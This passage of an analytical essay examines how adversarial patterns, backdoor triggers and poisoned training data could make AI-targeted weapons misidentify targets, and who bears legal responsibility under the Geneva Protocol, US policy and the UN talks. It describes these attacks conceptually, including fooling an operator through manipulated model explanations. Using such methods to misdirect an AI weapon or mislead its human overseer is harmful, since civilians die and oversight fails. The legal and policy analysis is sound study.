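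Such a case would also probably go unrecognised. The investigators of the Tornado's loss had its data recorder, its wreckage, and witnesses from both the aircraft's side and the battery's, and the two countries shared information openly. After a drone hits a bus in enemy territory, the people at the scene may have the wreckage and perhaps the remains of a pattern, but only the drone's owner has the model, and the owner may have just the last few seconds of video. Popular Science also notes that it is hard to tell in the field how an autonomous machine reached a decision.

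Suppose, as a guess, that investigators would identify and publish the cause in only 5% of such cases. The chance of no public case would then be about 36% if there had been 20 deadly incidents, and about 5% if there had been 60. On that assumption, the lack of public cases would be reasonable evidence against dozens of incidents but weak evidence against a handful.

Hiding attacks would be even harder to find, because they leave no detection to examine. If a drone gets through and kills people, the defenders may blame distance, weather or a slow crew. The attacker also has reason to keep quiet so the method can be used again, as does the defender, to avoid revealing a weakness. Incident monitors that rely on news reports, such as the OECD's, cannot record an unreported cause.

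An investigator could test whether an adversarial pattern caused a wrong label. They would run the weapon's stored images through the same version of the model, then edit the images to replace the suspected pattern with ordinary paint and run them again. If the model then gave the correct label, the pattern probably caused the error, but showing that somebody designed it to do so would take further evidence. The test requires that the weapon transmit its images before impact or carry a recorder that survives, and that its owner keep every version of the model.

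## Who is responsible in law when a pattern redirects a weapon

If an army lays out a pattern that makes an enemy drone strike a bus, the army can blame the enemy for launching the drone, and the enemy can blame the army for changing what it hit. No court seems to have decided such a case, since there is no public record of an adversarial input killing anyone.

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept some of its central rules as customary law, which binds every state. None of its articles mentions machine-learned models. The most detailed attempt to apply the treaty to adversarial inputs is a 2024 article on adversarial sunglasses by Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute. He mainly wants both sides to know beforehand who has to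 look out for civilians, so that neither leaves it to the other.

### The turtles in the market

Kwik's later post for the Lieber Institute, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), begins with a fictional massacre. An army, Alpha, occupies a town and guards it with AI-powered sentry guns. Its opponent, Beta, smuggles in 3D-printed turtles that the guns' software classifies as rifles, and a market vendor hands them out. The guns shoot dozens of villagers on their way home. After a public outcry, Alpha withdraws all the guns, which is a military gain for Beta.

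Kwik writes that this could happen today, which seems generous to Beta, because it would probably never have seen the software in Alpha's guns.

His other scenarios involve less bloodshed. In one, Beta's soldiers wear patches that hide them from an autonomous tank so that they can approach and destroy it. In another, they wear sunglasses that make the tank label them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In a third, they corrupt the tank's training data so that it fires on Alpha's own tanks. In a fourth, they make a surveillance system report dozens of civilians around a military site so that Alpha calls off a strike.

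### When using a pattern is itself an attack

Computer scientists call any attempt to fool a model an attack, but the legal term is narrower. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Using a sticker is not violent in itself, and lawyers had the same difficulty with computer viruses. Many now count an operation as an attack if its foreseeable consequences include death, injury or damage to objects. Kwik applies this test to patterns.

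The answer matters because only an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A side that is only defending itself has lighter duties. Article 48 requires it to distinguish civilians from combatants and direct its operations only against military objectives. Article 57(1) requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and Article 58 requires feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of the fighting.

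Kwik sorts the uses of a pattern by what the user wants to happen:

| What the user wants | Example | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon hits its own side | A tank labels friendly tanks as enemy tanks | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | The turtles | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | A drone labels ordinary roofs as tanks | Yes, if the user can foresee death, injury or damage |
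| The weapon misses the user's forces | Patches on uniforms | Usually not |
| The weapon makes more mistakes of any kind | A pattern that lowers accuracy in general | It depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The same pattern can fall in different rows depending on where and why it is used. If a banner that a drone misidentifies as a tank is placed in an empty desert, it harms no one and the enemy wastes a munition. If the user hangs it on an apartment block, deaths are foreseeable, and they are the purpose if the user chose the block in order to kill its residents.

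### Friendly fire

Using a pattern to turn an enemy's weapon on its own forces is lawful in principle, because enemy soldiers and tanks are legitimate targets whoever owns the weapon that hits them. But the user of the pattern becomes the attacker and takes on the duties in Article 57(2). They must do everything feasible to verify that the weapon will hit a military objective, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and refrain from the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

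Suppose Beta finds a way to make Alpha's drones attack Alpha's own fuel trucks. Beta may go ahead if the trucks are alone on a desert road, but if they are queuing outside a hospital, it must make the same calculation as if it were firing its own missile. If Beta expects excessive harm and proceeds anyway, the attack is indiscriminate under Article 51(5)(b), and those responsible may have committed a war crime under Article 85(3)(b).

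Kwik suggests that the user could trigger the error only when few civilians are nearby. This is feasible with a backdoor, because its owner decides when to display the trigger. A pattern printed on a truck works whenever a drone passes, so its user would have to consider the civilians along the truck's whole route.

### Redirecting fire towards civilians

The turtle case is legally simple because Beta wanted the villagers to die. Handing out the figurines was an attack that Beta made through Alpha's guns. It broke the ban in Article 51(2) on making civilians the object of attack, and Article 85(3)(a) may make it a war crime. Since the town is under occupation, the villagers could well be Beta's own citizens, but that would not excuse Beta, because Article 49(2) applies the rules on attacks to a country's own territory when the enemy controls it.

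It is harder to judge someone who does not care what the weapon hits, as long as it is not their own tanks. Kwik compares this to the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb residential areas by mistake. The British presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from the real targets, and the destruction of homes was a side effect.

Kwik goes further on this point than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 expert restatement of the law. Under the manual, people who interfere with an enemy weapon without taking it over completely take on the attacker's responsibility if they choose its targets, or intend it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. If they only foresee that it will fire indiscriminately, they may breach Articles 57(1) and 58(c), but the weapon's owner apparently remains the attacker. The legal scholar William Boothby similarly calls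 merely redirecting violence a "parry", which does not make the defender an attacker.

Kwik thinks foresight should be enough to make whoever uses the pattern share the duty to weigh civilian harm. The weapon's owner often cannot detect a pattern before it takes effect, so if the owner alone had this duty, nobody would be able to carry it out.

That is a good argument, but it is hard to limit to computed patterns. An inflatable tank in a village will also foreseeably draw fire, and a well-made one is just as hard to recognise from the air. Article 37(2) lists decoys among the lawful ruses of war. An army that puts a decoy next to houses may breach its duty of care, but on the traditional view it is not attacking anyone. If putting a pattern on a village roof is an attack because the strike is foreseeable, Kwik needs to explain why putting an inflatable tank in the village is not.

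Harm is also harder to foresee when the manipulation happens long before the weapon is used. Someone who corrupts a weapon's training data usually does not know when or where the enemy will use the weapon. Kwik considers the harm too uncertain then to require a calculation of civilian casualties, although the duty of constant care may still apply. But if the weapon is a gun that protects convoys from ambush, and the manipulation makes it less accurate only in towns, whoever corrupted the data can expect it to shoot civilians, even without knowing which town.

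### Hiding soldiers and trucks

Article 37(2) also lists camouflage as a lawful ruse, and a pattern that makes a detector miss a soldier has much the same effect. The soldier may use the pattern to get close to a tank and destroy it. Some lawyers would still call a hiding pattern an attack if it seriously damages the enemy's military capacity. Kwik leaves the question open because he thinks little depends on it. A weapon that misses its targets causes less violence, so the pattern's user could easily comply with the duty to take precautions.

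This assumes that the weapon holds its fire when it fails to recognize a truck. In the earlier example of a road with mixed traffic, the drones attacked other vehicles instead, and more of those were civilian. An army that knows how the enemy uses its drones could foresee this, so using the paint might count as an attack under Kwik's test after all.

It would be odd, though, to give a truck crew an attacker's duties for hiding, which the treaty expressly permits. The enemy decides how many munitions to send down a road full of civilians and what its drones do when they find few trucks, so the enemy is probably responsible for those strikes.

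### Posing as protected persons

Perfidy means inviting an enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Article 37(1) forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots is the standard example.

Sunglasses that make a tank label soldiers as ICRC staff resemble perfidy, but no person has believed the false label. Kwik sees two possible readings of the article on perfidy. In the first, the tank is an extension of its owner's will, so deceiving the tank deceives the owner. He prefers the second, in which the article refers to a human being, and a machine that runs its program has no beliefs to betray. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the label "ICRC" on a screen and cancels the strike, because the pattern has then misled a person.

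Beta's knowledge also matters. Its engineers cannot see which label the tank assigns, so they may notice only that it ignores soldiers who wear the sunglasses, without knowing whether it classifies them as medics or as bushes. It would then be hard to show that the engineers meant to abuse a protected status. Intent would be easier to show if they had copied the tank's software and computed a pattern to produce the label "ICRC".

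The question arises only if the weapon's software has a label for medics. Most hiding patterns in published experiments lower a detector's score until it reports nothing, so the software does not label the hidden object as a medic.

Kwik's preferred reading could endanger real medics. If soldiers regularly trick weapons into labelling them as medics, the enemy has a reason to program its weapons to disregard the label. The perfidy rule exists to prevent that loss of trust, which can happen whether or not a machine believes anything. Article 38, which forbids improper use of the red cross emblem, may not prohibit the trick either, because a person sees no emblem in a pattern that only software reads as a red cross.

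The imaginary civilians around a military site raise a question about human shielding. Article 51(7) forbids using the presence of civilians to protect a place from attack. Kwik is initially inclined to think Beta has not broken this rule, because it has put no actual civilian in danger. He compares the trick to spreading a false rumour that families live next to an arms depot. He accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite.

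### What the weapon's owner still has to do

If using a pattern counts only as a ruse, the weapon's owner is the sole attacker. A bomb that misses because the enemy misdirected it is still an attack by the side that dropped it. The owner therefore has to consider what the enemy is likely to try. Kwik says an army that releases badly poisoned weapons could be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

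Even if the pattern is an attack, the weapon's owner keeps some duties. One side's breach does not release the other, just as an army must still take civilian deaths into account when the enemy uses human shields. Kwik reads Articles 57(1) and 58 as requiring the owner to keep monitoring the weapon, step in when it unexpectedly endangers civilians, and make it resistant to manipulation. He limits this duty to manipulation that the owner can foresee and identify.

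That limit shifts as the owner learns more. Armies have known about adversarial inputs for years, so a commander could hardly claim not to know of the general danger, but might honestly not have foreseen the turtles. But after the first few deaths, anyone watching the sentry guns would know something was wrong. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. If an officer saw the second villager fall and left the guns on, Alpha would share responsibility for the later deaths.

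Suspending an attack requires somebody who is watching and can stop the weapon. When jamming has cut the link to a munition, the owner can take precautions only before launch, for instance by choosing a road without civilian traffic or setting a short time limit. This makes Sari's objection that nobody can finish verifying a target at activation more pressing, especially if a pattern appears on the road an hour later.

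Testing is part of the same duty. Article 36 requires states to examine, when they develop or buy a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A review that tests a detector only on clean images would reveal little about how it performs when the enemy interferes. But a test cannot include every pattern that somebody might compute later, so passing one would not settle whether the owner had been careful enough.

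Even on the side that owns the weapon, it can be unclear who is responsible. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks and an unlawful strike results, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. A pattern that imitates a tank would further weaken the link between the commander's decision and the strike.

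Kwik's test does not make clear who is responsible for some attacks on swarms. In his post for the Lieber Institute, he imagines an intruder drone that sends false messages to the rest of a swarm. The swarm's behaviour may then be unpredictable to both its owner and the intruder, so neither could foresee the harm.

It is also hard to prove what the user of a pattern knew or wanted, which Kwik would infer from the technology. A backdoor gives its maker so much control over the error and its timing that the maker almost certainly intended the result. Intent is harder to infer from a printed pattern, because the pattern could have produced a label that its designer did not expect. Usually only the weapon's owner can find out what went wrong, so Kwik urges owners to keep proper records, though an owner who fears blame has little reason to publish them.

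### Should a person remain as a fail-safe?

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) conclude that a person must stay involved in decisions about targets. The title refers to an experiment in which slight changes to pictures of school buses made a model label them ostriches.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent in deep learning, so no software update can remove it. It causes mistakes that people do not make. No operator would mistake a bus for an ostrich because of a few altered pixels, so an operator can catch the very errors that an adversarial input causes. They also argue that the law should require a high level of human control without waiting to see how serious the weaknesses are, because researchers keep finding new ones. They add that autonomous weapons could fail disastrously in conditions that their designers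 did not anticipate, even if the weapons one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average.

The argument is most convincing when the picture is clear, the pattern is conspicuous and the operator has enough time to look. It is weaker for radar and sonar, because the operator may depend on the software to interpret the data.

The operator may also see only what the software reports, not the scene itself. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent can fool the software that advises a human and even manipulate its explanations. In one study, the software still labelled a slightly altered picture of a truck correctly, but attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An operator who checked that explanation might reject a correct label. The Lieber Institute post raises the legal questions of whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the compromised advice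 and whether the opponent could foresee that they would.

People took part in the decisions that led to the Patriot shootdowns, but they had little time and trusted the system's label. Amoroso and colleagues accept autonomy in purely defensive systems that target objects, such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx, because these react faster than people can. The Patriot is also a defensive system, so this exemption seems safe only where no crewed aircraft could be in the area.

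Armies want autonomy because an opponent can jam the link, and a drone that has to wait for approval is then useless. But the drone's labels are no more reliable when the link is jammed, so an army that cannot keep the link open could restrict such drones to places where a wrong label would not kill civilians.

Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal by a committee of robotics and arms control experts to make human control verifiable. Each weapon would automatically record what its operators did in every engagement, and a treaty body could request the record if it suspected a violation. These records would help establish whether the owner took precautions, but would provide much less evidence about the intentions of whoever made the pattern.

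### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy deals with enemy interference mainly through testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets guidelines to make failures rarer and less harmful. It requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against an opponent who adapts and uses feasible countermeasures. The 2012 version already listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, along with human error and faulty code, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

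The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the circumstances. That level may be lower than Amoroso and colleagues want, because the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

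The directive also does not ban weapons that a pattern can fool. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, said in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as the military news site Breaking Defense reported. Because the directive is internal policy, it gives the victims of a strike no rights.

The 2023 version is probably still in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year, but no updated text appears to be public.

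*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would matter for adversarial inputs because a pattern may mislead such software long before anyone launches a munition. The munition may then accurately hit the object the software wrongly selected.

### The UN talks

The review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 did not settle whether the future rules will be binding. The expert group may recommend turning its instrument into a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open".

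Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria and five others had formally proposed negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The talks take place under a convention that has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument, but that vote does not override the consensus rule in Geneva.

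Neither news report mentions a provision on manipulated sensors in the November decision. Under the expert group's non-binding principles from 2019, which Kwik cites, states developing such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. This wording fits a printed pattern poorly, because the person using it hacks nothing and the camera accurately records what is in front of it.

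The ICRC's proposals could cover patterns more directly. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, such as the sentry guns in Kwik's story, and weapons whose effects nobody can predict well enough. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an adversarial input can suddenly make an otherwise predictable weapon unpredictable. Negotiators would have to decide whether to judge a weapon by how it behaves in ordinary conditions or when an enemy is trying to fool it. Under the second standard, a ban might cover most weapons that use a learned model to choose their targets, and the states building them would be unlikely to accept that.
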